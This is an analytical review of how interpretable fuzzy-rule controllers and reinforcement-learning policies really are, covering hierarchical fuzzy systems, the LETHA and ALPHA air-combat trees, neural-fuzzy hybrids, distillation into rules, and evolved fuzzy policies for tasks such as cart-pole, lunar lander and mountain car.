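Hüllermeier is sceptical of hierarchical fuzzy systems in general because they are hard to design, few practitioners have adopted them, and they may make fuzzy systems even less interpretable. Hüllermeier suggests fuzzy pattern trees as an alternative. These are also hierarchies, but each node combines its inputs with one simple function instead of a table of rules.

In *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (2020), Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues asked 25 people at a fuzzy-systems conference to rank three classifiers for iris flowers by how interpretable they seemed, with 1 as the best rank. All three classifiers used the same four measurements, and a printed card showed each one's layout, fuzzy sets and rules.

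| | Flat | Tournament | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, two sets per input | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Average rank | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Rules, three sets per input | 81 | 27 | 27 |
| Average rank | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

About three quarters of the participants put the tournament first in each case. The chain had the same number of rules as the tournament but did only about as well as the flat system, even when the flat system had three times as many rules. Participants evidently cared about more than the number of rules, and a long chain of dependent tables may be as tiring to read as a long list.

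In a second study, 40 people compared pairs of controllers for a rotary crane, this time from cards that showed only the layout and structure of the rules. Twenty-one preferred a controller with a single rule base to a version split into two tables, 11 preferred the split version, and eight saw no difference. When the single rule base was compared with another two-table version, 20 preferred the single rule base and 12 preferred the split version. Yet the numerical index that Razak and colleagues used, which mostly counts rules and conditions, gives the single rule base a lower score than any table in the two split versions.

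Both studies recorded people's impressions without testing whether they could predict an output. Razak and colleagues accept that a hierarchy is easier to interpret if it mirrors a familiar structure in the world, but their index leaves this out, so it would give the same score whether u stood for "danger" or for nothing. Razak, Garibaldi and Wagner (2024) have since addressed how designers should build such systems in *A Comprehensive Guideline to Design Interpretable Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*.

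### Genetic fuzzy trees for air combat

Some fuzzy hierarchies control simulated combat aircraft. A genetic fuzzy tree is a set of connected fuzzy systems that a genetic algorithm trains together. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the method with LETHA, a program that defends a squadron of four unmanned aircraft on a fixed route. Each aircraft can shoot down incoming missiles with a laser that recharges slowly or with a limited stock of its own missiles. LETHA has eight fuzzy systems, four of which share one design.

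| Fuzzy system | Inputs | Output | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Mission time left, known threats left | Act cowardly, normally or bravely | 9 |
| Weapon selection | Laser capability, missiles left, laser effectiveness | Laser or missile | 36 |
| Laser control | Time to next target, enemy missiles in the air, squadron's missiles, squadron's laser capability | How long to wait before firing | 192 |
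| Role assignment | Laser capability and missiles left, relative to the squadron | Role 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 30 |
| Weapon control, one per role | Laser capacity, laser delay, missiles left | Laser, delayed laser, missile, or both | 4 × 36 |

That makes 411 learned rules, which an auditor could read in a little over an hour at ten seconds each. The genetic algorithm stores them as a string of 411 digits, plus 37 digits for shifting the fuzzy sets. Ernest and colleagues calculate that one flat system for the same task would need a string of about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ digits. They acknowledge that a perfectly trained flat system would perform at least as well, because splitting the problem ignores some interactions between inputs.

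Most of LETHA's variables have names that an air force officer would understand, but its roles do not. When jamming cuts the radio link, each aircraft follows the role it last received. "Role 3" is defined only by its own 36 rules, which the genetic algorithm wrote. An auditor who reads "if missiles left are low compared with the squadron, take role 3" therefore can't tell what the aircraft will do without studying those 36 rules.

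The named outputs also depend on code outside the rules. For "cowardly", that code adds threats that don't exist, so a cowardly squadron tries to launch twelve shots against six missiles. An auditor who had only the rules might instead expect the squadron to flee or save its weapons.

Ernest and colleagues added the confidence system after watching simulations in which the squadron was being destroyed with unused weapons on board, though the named branches may have made it easier to decide where to make the repair. In twelve new missions, LETHA succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, although the researchers had first given each mission enough defensive missiles for a success rate of about 90 per cent. They call the controllers "easily understandable by operators", but print none of the trained rules and report no test in which an operator read them.

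ALPHA, the successor, is much larger. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes a tree with more than 150 inputs that controls a flight of fighters in air-to-air combat. The tree has branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness.

They explain only the defensiveness branch in detail. Its first table combines the distance between two aircraft with their altitudes to give the threat's "effective range". The second combines effective range with the threat's bearing and turning rate to give a defensiveness between 0 and 100 per cent. This number alone determines when to fire defensively and which aircraft should evade a missile whose target is unknown. It also helps to set tactics and angles of approach.

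A pilot could probably check both tables, since effective range is a familiar idea and a threat should become more serious as it comes closer. The auditor also has to learn a reused variable only once. But a fault in the effective-range table would spread to every branch that relies on it. A deep tree also lacks the short paths from sensor to actuator that Elkan thought had helped early fuzzy controllers succeed.

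Training can also change what a named variable measures. While training ALPHA, the developers subtracted the aircraft's defensiveness from its score to reward it for staying out of danger. Ernest and Cohen do not specify whether the training search could also alter the tables that compute defensiveness. If it could, a table that gave lower numbers would raise the score without making any aircraft safer, and "20 per cent defensive" would no longer mean what the designers intended.

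Ernest and Cohen write that some forms of fuzzy logic have "essentially no 'hidden layer'", in contrast to other learning methods. Yet effective range sits where a hidden unit would in a neural network, although the designers decided in advance what it should stand for. That is an advantage, but little published material is available to judge how far it extends. The paper gives no total number of rules, and the radio station WVXU, in *UC grad beats Air Force simulated sparring match*, called ALPHA's details "somewhat secretive". If every table had two inputs with five sets per input, and each of 150 inputs appeared once, the tree would have 149 × 25 = 3,725 rules for a single output.

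The paper's main assessment of ALPHA came from Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel who had trained fighter pilots. It was not independent, because Lee is one of the paper's authors and helped to develop ALPHA's tactics. Lee fought ALPHA repeatedly in the simulator and never scored a kill. That is some evidence of ALPHA's skill as an opponent, but Lee's task was to beat it, not to explain or predict it from its rules. (Ernest and Cohen also describe converting the tree into logic for a computer to check, which would not depend on anyone reading it.)

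### A neural network in front of the rules

In a genetic fuzzy tree, people choose the intermediate variables. Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025), in *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, left that choice to training. Their policy balances the cart-pole, and it works in four steps:

1. A layer of 128 neurons receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of the four readings, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not.
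2. A second layer does the same with those 128 numbers and produces 127 learned features.
3. The features drive 16 Gaussian membership functions, which give the firing strengths of the rules.
4. The rules' consequents, which are linear formulas, combine into one score for pushing left and one for pushing right.

They trained the network and the rules together with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. All four training runs reached the maximum return of 500 within 20,000 updates. One became unsteady between about 40,000 and 60,000 updates but recovered. The results were much steadier than with an earlier version trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action.

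Shankar and colleagues present this as a step toward explainable controllers, but they print no rules, and it is hard to see what a printed rule would explain. Its conditions would refer to a network's outputs instead of something readable like "the pole is leaning right", and its consequents would be formulas in the same learned features.

The design comes from *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems*, which compared it with an ordinary neural network on the same task. The fuzzy policy had 17,407 parameters and the ordinary network had 17,410. Judging by the layer sizes, 17,023 of the fuzzy policy's parameters, or 98 per cent, are in the two layers before the rules. The fuzzy policy is almost the same neural network with a different final stage. Counting the rules would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal the policy hidden inside a membership function in Watkins's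 two-rule construction.

A much smaller network is enough to show why its features are hard to name. Suppose it has two neurons, which calculate

h₁ = max(0, θ + 0.1ω) and h₂ = max(0, θ − 2)

and one feature, z = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂). A rule applies when z is about 2. These four states all satisfy it exactly:

| State of the pole | θ | ω | h₁ | h₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost upright and still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
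| Upright and swinging right | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaning right and swinging back | 4 | −20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaning further right and swinging back faster | 8 | −40 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

No ordinary word covers these four states and excludes the others. The real policy has 128 neurons in its first layer and 127 features.

### Tracing features back to the sensors

The designers of the Q-learning version tried to interpret their rules by plotting the membership functions before and after training, with the rules for pushing left in blue and those for pushing right in red. They concede that they "cannot see exactly what inputs the rules are related to". But they noticed that the curves had spread out, with some blue curves moving left and some red ones moving right. Since negative readings mean the cart or pole is moving left, they took this as a sign that the policy had learned to move the cart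 in the opposite direction to the pole.

This reading doesn't hold up. If the blue curves did respond to a pole moving left, the policy would push the cart in the same direction as the pole, which is correct but the opposite of the explanation given. The horizontal axis also shows the network's output, and nothing in training makes a low output stand for "left". The spread of the curves is just as hard to interpret. Doubling a feature and the centres and widths of its curves, while halving the feature's coefficients in the consequents, would spread the curves out without changing any action.

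By contrast, the same paper's rules for the game Asteroids took distances and angles to threats and targets as inputs. The designers wrote the rules and fuzzy sets by hand, and the training algorithm adjusted only the outputs, so the words in the rules kept their meanings. But the designers had to build a working controller first, and training improved it only slightly.

Shankar and colleagues propose using SHAP or LIME to attribute actions to particular rules. Both are standard tools for estimating how much each part of a model's input contributed to an output. Estimating each rule's contribution is hardly necessary, because its weighted consequent already gives its exact contribution to the score. But knowing that rule 9 contributed most to a leftward action does not help an auditor much if nobody can describe the states in which rule 9 fires.

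Applying such tools to the four sensor readings would be more useful, and part of the resulting explanation would be exact for neurons of this type. Every feature is a linear formula of the readings as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive output. In the small example, z equals 2θ + 0.2ω near the first state in the table and θ + 0.2ω + 2 near the third. An auditor can therefore translate any rule into angles and velocities, though each translation holds only near one state.

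But the translation changes across the four-dimensional space of readings. Each neuron in the first layer divides that space in two, and 128 such divisions can create up to 11,017,633 regions. The second layer divides them further. A trained network may use far fewer, but an auditor would still have to find the ones that matter. This approach makes a single action easier to explain, much as it would for an ordinary neural network, but leaves the policy as a whole about as opaque as before.

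### Policies that act on camera images

With four named sensors, a designer can remove the network and write rules about the readings, but this doesn't work with a camera. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and a rule such as "if pixel 3,412 is dark, push left" would be easy to read but useless, because the same pixel shows something different whenever the camera moves. Something has to turn the pixels into more useful quantities before the rules can apply.

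If training chooses those quantities, the auditor faces the cart-pole problem on a larger scale, because the local formula for each feature has 7,056 coefficients instead of four. A heat map of these coefficients over the image would show where the policy is sensitive but not what it has recognised there. The fuzzy rules in such a policy show only how the last few numbers combine, which is a small part of what an overseer needs to know.

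The alternative is to choose the quantities in advance, as in ALPHA. A designer could train one network to estimate the pole's angle and angular velocity from images, then write ordinary fuzzy rules about those estimates. An auditor could read the rules as before and test the network separately against a real angle sensor. The policy would lose any image information that the chosen quantities leave out, and training the network would require correct measurements.

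Even then, the rules describe the network's estimates, not the pole itself. If the network underestimates every angle by 3°, the effect on the toy controller is the same as shifting both angle curves 3° to the right. An auditor can find a fixed error like a shifted curve by looking at the membership functions, but inspecting the rules and curves would not reveal the network's error, which can also vary with the lighting or the background.

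## Extracting fuzzy rules from a trained neural policy

A designer can also keep the neural network and train a separate set of fuzzy rules to imitate it, which is a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning can then find a good policy without any restriction on its form, and people can read the rules instead of the network. Distilling policies into fuzzy rules is still rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 34 works that explain a policy through a simpler copy, of which 17 use decision trees and only two use rules.

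### From recorded actions to rules

Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. Collect data. The designer runs the teacher and records each state together with the action the teacher took.
2. Place the rules. A clustering algorithm makes one rule from each group of similar states.
3. Fit the consequents. With the sets fixed, least squares finds the numbers or linear formulas that best reproduce the recorded actions. Each state counts towards a rule in proportion to the rule's firing strength.
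4. Run the copy. The designer lets the copy control the machine, and measures how well it does the task and how closely it reproduces the teacher's actions, which is its fidelity.

The last step can fail even when the copy appears to fit the recordings very well. A teacher that balances a pole well may never let it lean more than 2°, so the recordings contain no larger angles. If a small error by the copy lets the pole reach 5°, the copy has to extrapolate, and its next error is likely to be larger.

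Designers have two common remedies. One is to disturb the teacher while recording. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds random noise to the teacher's actions, which pushes the machine into near-failure states it would otherwise avoid. The other is to let the copy control the machine while the teacher supplies the correct action for every state the copy reaches. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") does this repeatedly, retraining the copy on the growing dataset.

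Neither remedy accounts for which of the copy's errors matter. An action error of 0.1 may be harmless in mid-flight but cause a crash just above the ground. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that most methods only minimise the distance between the two policies' actions, although reinforcement learning also provides estimates of an action's value.

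### How far an audit of the copy covers the teacher

If engineers replace the network with the extracted fuzzy rules, auditing the rules means auditing the policy in use. Fidelity to the network then matters only because rules that match it closely are more likely to do the task well. But if the network stays in control and the rules serve as its explanation, the audit covers the network only as far as the two agree.

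Suppose a neural policy and the fuzzy copy extracted from it choose different actions in a share δ of states, and an auditor proves that the copy never takes a certain forbidden action. The neural policy can then take that action only where the two disagree, which is at most a share δ of states. With 98 per cent fidelity, δ is 2 per cent. For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, the proof therefore fails to cover an average of one decision a second.

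Even this bound holds only if states occur as often as they did in the test data. If one state in 1,000 is an emergency, a fuzzy copy that is wrong in every emergency can still have 99.9 per cent fidelity to the network. Its rule for emergencies may be an extrapolation from ordinary operation. The network returns an action for any state, so an auditor can construct emergency states and compare the two policies directly, but it is hard to know which ones to construct.

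### Two to six rules

*Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022) describes fuzzy copies of networks that had learned three simple tasks: cart-pole, mountain car, and a lunar lander with four possible actions. During training, the fuzzy copy chose the actions, apart from occasional random ones, and the original network labelled the states. Each rule's consequent was a list of constants, one score per action, and the policy took the action with the highest score blended across the rules.

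Each condition also had an importance, an exponent applied to the degree to which a reading fit the condition. With an importance of 0.07, a degree of 0.1 becomes 0.85, so the condition has little effect. After training, Gevaert and colleagues removed conditions with an importance below 0.01 and merged nearly identical fuzzy sets.

Two rules each were enough for the cart-pole and the car. The cart-pole rules depended almost entirely on how fast the tip of the pole was moving. The car's rules used only its velocity and amounted to pushing in whichever direction it was already going, an insight into the policy that a reader can get in a minute.

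Even here, the rules don't show where the policy switches between actions. The car's rule for leftward motion scores the three actions (left, no push, right) at 4.61, 0.47 and −9.53, and its rule for rightward motion scores them at −0.42, −0.50 and 2.62. The leftward rule's scores are much further apart, so the car pushes left whenever that rule has more than about 18 per cent of the weight.

The lander was harder to copy. With four rules, the fuzzy policy matched the teacher in about half of the runs, and six rules gave more consistent results. Gevaert and colleagues left out the leg-contact sensors because their 0-or-1 readings produced degenerate fuzzy sets. They concede that the resulting policy is not easy to summarise. They also tried training fuzzy policies without a teacher, but this failed on all three tasks, even with two or three times as many rules.

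### Sixteen rules for a lunar lander

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) used the continuous version of the lander, in which the policy sets the main engine and the side boosters with two numbers between −1 and 1. Their teacher had two layers of 64 neurons and had trained for 50,000 steps. They recorded 5,000 pairs of states and actions, equivalent to 100 seconds of flight at the simulator's 50 steps a second, and kept a fifth of them for validation.

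They clustered the states, made one TSK rule per cluster, and fitted a linear formula for each action. They tried Gaussian fuzzy sets and triangular ones that reach zero 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. For comparison, they also trained a small neural network and a decision tree, which divides the states by yes-or-no questions and gives one fixed action for each group, or leaf. All results are averages over five runs. The typical error in the last column is the root mean squared error.

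| Copy | Fidelity | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rules, triangular sets | 97.8% | 0.0007 | 0.026 |
| 8 rules, triangular sets | 95.8% | 0.0012 | 0.034 |
| 16 rules, triangular sets | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 0.073 |
| 16 rules, Gaussian sets | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 0.061 |
| Network with 32 hidden neurons | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
| Decision tree with 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 0.086 |

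Araballi and colleagues stress that the 16 rules beat the tree by 21 points in fidelity, the percentage of actions that match. They do not specify how close two actions must be to count as a match, and the typical errors of 0.073 and 0.086 are much closer together than one would expect from the percentages.

The fuzzy copy is also larger than the tree. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 thresholds and 32 output values. Sixteen fuzzy rules on eight inputs need 256 numbers for the fuzzy sets and 288 for the formulas, or 544 in all. That is more than the 354 in the small network, which Araballi and colleagues describe as having no interpretability.

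They prefer triangular sets because they concentrate the weight on fewer rules, with about 1.2 effective rules compared with 1.4 for Gaussian sets. They say this doesn't reduce fidelity, which is true of the fidelity percentage, but the mean squared error is over 40 per cent higher. Triangular sets can also leave a state with no active rule. The study's coverage score of 0.933 can't rule this out, because it is calculated for each input separately.

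The study also doesn't report whether any copy could land. It finds that the teacher and copy follow similar flight paths from the same ten starting points, but the flight it plots lasts 50 steps, or one second.

### Why fewer rules fitted better

Oddly, four rules imitate the teacher better than sixteen. Araballi and colleagues suggest that the teacher has only a few dominant modes of behaviour, and that sixteen rules split these modes or fit noise.

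Noise in the recorded actions is unlikely to have caused the increase in error. If the errors were measured on the validation data, as seems intended, the noise can be at most about 0.0007, the error with four rules. With sixteen rules, each formula has nine coefficients and an average of 250 training states, so fitting noise of that size would add roughly 0.0007 × 9/250, or 0.000025, to the error. Even if only a tenth of those states had significant weight, it would add about 0.00025, far less than the actual increase of 0.0046.

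Splitting the modes shouldn't do much harm either. If one linear formula works throughout a region, four rules that share the region can all use it, and their weighted average will be the same formula. Something in the fitting must have prevented this.

One candidate is the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. For a single input, it multiplies the fitted slope by S/(S + λ), where λ is the penalty's strength and S is the spread of the input in the rule's data, weighted by firing strength. Araballi and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 as they added rules, but S shrinks because each rule has fewer states. Suppose the input's variance within a region is 0.1 and each of the eight conditions holds to degree 0.5 on average, which gives a firing strength of about 0.004. With four rules, each has about 1,000 states, so S is about 0.4 and the slope keeps 80 per cent of its size. With sixteen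 rules, S is about 0.1 and the slope is halved.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Gaussian sets give higher firing strengths, so the penalty should affect them less. Their error was lower, at 0.0037, but still five times that of the four-rule copy. Varying λ would have shown how much of the difference the penalty caused.

The most useful missing test is a plain linear policy, which is the same as a single rule. Fidelity rose each time the number of rules fell, and four rules did better than the network that Araballi and colleagues call the "fidelity ceiling". One rule might have done as well as four. If so, there would be no separate modes to discover in the teacher, and an auditor could read 18 numbers instead of the 136 in the four-rule copy.

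Other researchers begin with a single linear policy. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses one to copy the teacher, although it can imitate only part of the teacher's behaviour. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, start with one linear formula and add another only where the average error exceeds a threshold, so each additional rule is evidence that a simpler policy was not enough. They also merge neighbouring regions with similar formulas. On a navigation task and the car in the valley, their copies matched or slightly outperformed the teacher.

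### Auditing the printed rules

Araballi and colleagues print four of their sixteen rules, each with an interpretation in words, so a reader can try to audit them. An auditor first needs to know what the commands do. According to the simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the main engine is off when its command is below 0, and its power rises from 50 to 100 per cent as the command goes from 0 to 1. The side boosters are off when their command is between −0.5 and 0.5.

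The direction of the side thrust is harder to establish. Gymnasium states that a command above 0.5 fires the "right booster", which could mean a booster on the right or one that pushes to the right. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning toolkit, gives the side engines the opposite names. The simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, settles the question. For an upright lander, a positive command produces an impulse to the right and a negative one an impulse to the left. The code also cuts any command outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest limit. (This is an older version, but Gymnasium's list of later changes doesn't mention the thrusters.)

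| Rule | Printed command (main, side) | Interpretation by Araballi and colleagues | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: left of the pad, drifting left | 0.36, 0.71 | Moderate upward thrust, strong push right | Main engine at 68%, push right at 71% |
| 3: far left, very high, rising | 0.41, −1.74 | Strong upward thrust, aggressive push right | Main engine at 71%, push left at full power |
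| 10: tilted | −0.37, 0.02 | Main engine nearly off, minimal side thrust | All engines off |
| 14: near the centre, drifting left | 0.20, −0.08 | Gentle upward thrust, small push right | Main engine at 60%, no side thrust |

The interpretation of the side thrust is right only for rule 1. The side thrusts in rules 1 and 3 have opposite signs, so they can't both push right, whichever sign means right. Taken literally, rule 3 uses full power to push a lander that is already far to the left even further left.

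That doesn't prove that the copy behaves this way, because the printed rules are incomplete. Each consequent is a linear formula, but Araballi and colleagues print only one number per action. If −1.74 is the formula's constant term, the other terms could reverse the push. For example, the rule applies at a height of about 3.04, so a height coefficient of 0.74 would add 2.25 and turn the command into a push to the right. If −1.74 is instead the formula's value at the centre of the rule, the command there is a push to the left. They do not specify which it is.

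Conditions are missing too. Rule 10 reads, in effect, "if the lander is tilted, turn everything off". As printed, it would cut the thrust of a tilted lander even at low altitude and high speed, because it has no condition on either. Araballi and colleagues write that an expert would immediately flag a rule that did this, and that their rules don't. The method described in the paper multiplies the degrees for all eight inputs, so the full rule should apply only near the heights and speeds of its own cluster, but an auditor can't see what those are.

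The explanation for rule 10 is also doubtful. Araballi and colleagues say cutting the thrust lets gravity realign the lander. Gravity pulls evenly on a lander in free flight and doesn't turn it, so the lander would stay tilted unless it was already rotating.

The heights are also odd. The source code starts the lander at a height of about 1.41 in the simulator's units, yet rule 1 applies around 1.98 and rule 3 around 3.04, above the documented limit of 2.5. The teacher may sometimes have flown upwards out of view, or the rules may use standardised values, which measure how far a reading is from the average. In that case, "negative" horizontal position would mean left of the average position rather than left of the pad, and "zero" vertical velocity would mean falling at the average speed rather than hovering.

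Reading the rules quickly revealed these problems, which would have been unlikely with a list of network weights. But they are problems with the explanation, and they don't show what the teacher does when the lander is far to the left. The easiest way to find out is to run the network from that state.

### Crisp rules on combined inputs

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts crisp rules instead of fuzzy ones. Its algorithm repeatedly divides the states in two, using conditions on weighted sums of several inputs. It then fits a linear formula for each action in each region, merges neighbouring regions where one formula is enough, and drops inputs that have little effect. To cover states outside the teacher's usual path, it adds noise to typical states and records the teacher's action in each. It also uses a DAgger loop, keeping the states where the copy's actions differ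 most from the teacher's.

They tested copies on nine tasks, including the continuous lunar lander, with a teacher trained for two million steps. The comparison included Cubist, a standard algorithm whose rules have single-input conditions and linear formulas, and RuleFit, which combines rules into one linear formula. They measured the size of each copy by counting its coefficients and conditions.

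| Copy of the lunar lander policy | Share of teacher's reward | Mean squared error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID, up to 4 successive splits | 90% | 0.071 | 316 |
| Cubist, 50 rules | 88% | 0.064 | 1,161 |
| Cubist, 1 rule | 42% | 0.110 | 14 |
| RuleFit, 21 rules | 79% | 0.100 | 137 |
| Decision tree, up to 14 successive splits | 39% | 0.102 | 4,099 |

Cubist with one rule is effectively the linear baseline that Araballi and colleagues lack. It kept only 42 per cent of the reward, and Cubist's error fell steadily with more rules, so this teacher was not close to linear. The other teacher could still be, since it learned by a different algorithm in a fortieth of the steps. But this result makes it risky to conclude from one network that landing takes only a few simple rules.

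The table also shows that average error is a poor guide to performance. RuleFit and the decision tree have almost the same error, but RuleFit earns twice the reward. When Cubist went from one rule to two, its error fell from 0.110 to 0.107, but its share of the reward dropped from 42 per cent to about zero.

For an auditor, crisp rules have the advantage that exactly one applies in each state, so its formula gives the exact command and slope. The price is a jump at the border. In the pendulum policy that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print, one border lies where

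0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89ω = 0.87

Here x and y give the position of the pendulum's tip and ω its angular velocity, all scaled from 0 to 1. For an upright pendulum (x = 1, y = 0.5), the torque, which can only range from −2 to 2, jumps from about +1.1 to −1.2 as ω rises from 0.53 to 0.54. But the border where this happens is written down, so an auditor can find it with a little arithmetic.

Conditions that combine several readings are harder to put into words. The pendulum condition depends mostly on angular velocity, so "swinging fast" is a fair label. A condition for a simulated swimmer combines five readings, and the researchers seem to have misread the rule. They say its region is where the swimmer is folded and both joints apply positive torque. But the angle that matters most for the region has coefficients of −0.8 and −2.1 in the two torque formulas, so folding further makes both torques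 more negative unless other terms compensate.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the teacher. Many machines are symmetrical, so a policy that handles a situation well on one side should handle its mirror image equally well. They took random rules from the copy, mirrored their conditions, and let the mirrored rules override the teacher wherever they applied. If the reward rose significantly, the teacher had been acting poorly in those states. They tested 25 mirrored rules at a time on copies of increasing size and improved the lunar lander policy in eight of nine runs, by up to 5.8 per cent.

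The mirrored rules are educated guesses, because the exact mirror image of the formula kx + c is kx − c, but the method leaves the constant unchanged. Testing in the simulator then shows which guesses work, so nobody has to understand the rules. Ordinary decision trees, which are much larger, eventually led to improvements in every run, by up to 4.9 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a copy can help to find faults in its teacher policy, but not that people find them by reading the copy.

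Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate the copies' interpretability from 1 to 5, leaving a survey of human readers for future work. For the lunar lander, ORCAID averaged 3.6 and the decision tree 1.6. ORCAID's score fell from 4.3 for the car in the valley (copy size 24) to 2.6 for a simulated two-legged runner (copy size 3,215).

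## From cart-pole to walking robots

A distilled copy of a network may be larger than its task requires, because it has to reproduce the network's oddities along with its useful behavior. Researchers can avoid this by training a policy in readable form from the start. Since 2017 they have done so for machines ranging from a car with two inputs to a four-legged robot with 27 inputs.

### Rules found by a particle swarm

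In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2017), Hein, Hentschel and colleagues developed a method for industrial plants, where learning by trial and error is too dangerous. They recorded how a simulated machine responded to random actions and trained small neural networks to predict its next state. A particle swarm then searched for rules that performed well when tested on the networks' predictions. Each particle is a complete rule base written as a string of numbers, and is drawn towards the best rule base it has found so far and the best one its neighbours have found.

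Every rule has a Gaussian set on each input and a constant as its consequent. With D inputs, a rule takes 2D + 1 numbers, and one more number for the whole policy sets how sharply the output rises. A two-rule policy for cart-pole, which has four inputs, so takes 19 numbers. The task is symmetrical and the second rule mirrors the first, so the swarm had to find only ten of them.

Hein and colleagues compared their rules with neural fitted Q iteration, a method from 2005. Two rules were enough for the mountain car (the car in the valley) and for balancing the cart-pole. Four were enough to swing a hanging pole up and balance it, which the neural method never learned. The balancing rules needed a lot of data. With 100,000 recorded steps they scored −1.3 and the neural method −1.8, but with 1,000 steps they scored −9.0 and the neural method −1.4. The networks trained on so little data wrongly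 predicted that a fallen pole could recover, and the swarm found rules that relied on this error.

The rules are fairly easy to read. Both mountain-car rules fire most strongly at nearly the same position, so position hardly matters and the policy mostly pushes in the direction of travel. The swing-up policy has two pairs of mirrored rules. One rule pushes right when the cart is on the left and moving further left while the pole falls to the right. Another pushes right when the cart is right of centre and the pole hangs down. No rule describes a balanced pole. Hein and colleagues explain that balancing comes from the rules interacting, so someone reading them one at a time would not find the balancing behaviour the task requires.

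Inspecting the balancing rules also revealed a fault. At 2.3 to the right of centre, with the pole upright and everything at rest, the first rule pushes the cart further right and off the track, which ends at 2.4. The policy had done well from every test state, but every training run had started within 0.5 of the centre.

The failure is real, but the direction of the push is not the mistake it appears to be. To bring the cart back to the left without dropping the pole, a controller must first tip the pole to the left, and it does that by moving the cart to the right. The linear controllers in a later comparison by Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, do the same. One of them is

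force = 6.98θ + 2θ′ + ρ + 0.94ρ′

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and a prime means the rate of change. At ρ = 2.3 with everything else at zero, the force is positive, a push to the right. An auditor who "corrected" the fuzzy rule to push left would tip the pole to the right, and the cart would then have to chase it towards the end of the track. The rule needs a gentler push where there is little room, not a push the other way.

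That comparison gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded steps and measured a penalty, where lower is better. The best fuzzy policies, with up to six rules, averaged 2.69, and a neural network tuned by the same swarm averaged 2.83. A hand-tuned conventional controller scored 3.04. The fuzzy policy with two rules scored 2.72. The equation above, with four coefficients, scored 2.73, so on this task the fuzzy rules did little better than a one-line formula.

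Hein and colleagues also explain why the swarm method does not scale well. Every rule has a condition on every input, relevant or not, so a Walker2d rule would need 34 numbers for its fuzzy sets alone. A variant that selects which inputs to include produced a two-rule cart-pole policy that used three of the four inputs, but the penalty rose to 3.30.

For a physical cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors, they used algebraic formulas instead of fuzzy rules. The policy could draw on the last ten sets of readings, or 50 numbers, and the search found a formula that balances the pole using five of those numbers. One of its terms divides an earlier angle by the sum of 0.65 and an earlier angular velocity. A reader can see at once that the output grows without limit as that velocity approaches −0.65, and can check whether the pole ever reaches that velocity.

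### Three rules for the mountain car

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2021), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, evolved fuzzy sets and rules in two separate populations and scored the combinations on both performance and complexity. Their best mountain-car policy, from a method they call Fuzzy MoCoCo, has four fuzzy sets for position and four for velocity. That makes a grid of 16 cells, and the policy fills only five of them. After merging, it has three rules:

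1. If the car is on the left and its velocity is low, push left.
2. If the car is far left, on the left or far right, and its velocity is high, push right.
3. If the car is on the right and its velocity is very high, push right.

Velocity is negative when the car rolls left, so "low" means moving left, not moving slowly. Read this way, the policy backs the car up the left slope, then drives it right once it starts rolling down. From 30 starting positions near the valley floor, it reached the goal in 96.17 steps on average, compared with about 96 for a near-optimal policy calculated on a fine grid. Over 30 runs of the search, filling more than five cells brought no improvement.

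This is close to the best case for auditing, yet the rules give no action in some states. For example, a car that is exactly "on the right" with exactly "high" velocity matches no rule. The search gave the worst possible score to any policy that reached such a state, so the winning policy avoided them in all 30 test runs, which covered roughly 2,900 states. It could still reach one from a different start.

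Bishop and colleagues describe that gap as deliberate, because a car low on the right slope at moderate speed lacks the momentum to reach the top by pushing right. But leaving out a rule doesn't stop the policy from pushing right. In nearly every state around the centre of the empty cell, rules from neighbouring cells fire weakly, and most of the rules around the gap are rules for pushing right. The policy takes the action with the larger share of the total firing strength, so a weak rule with no opposition determines the action just as a strong one would.

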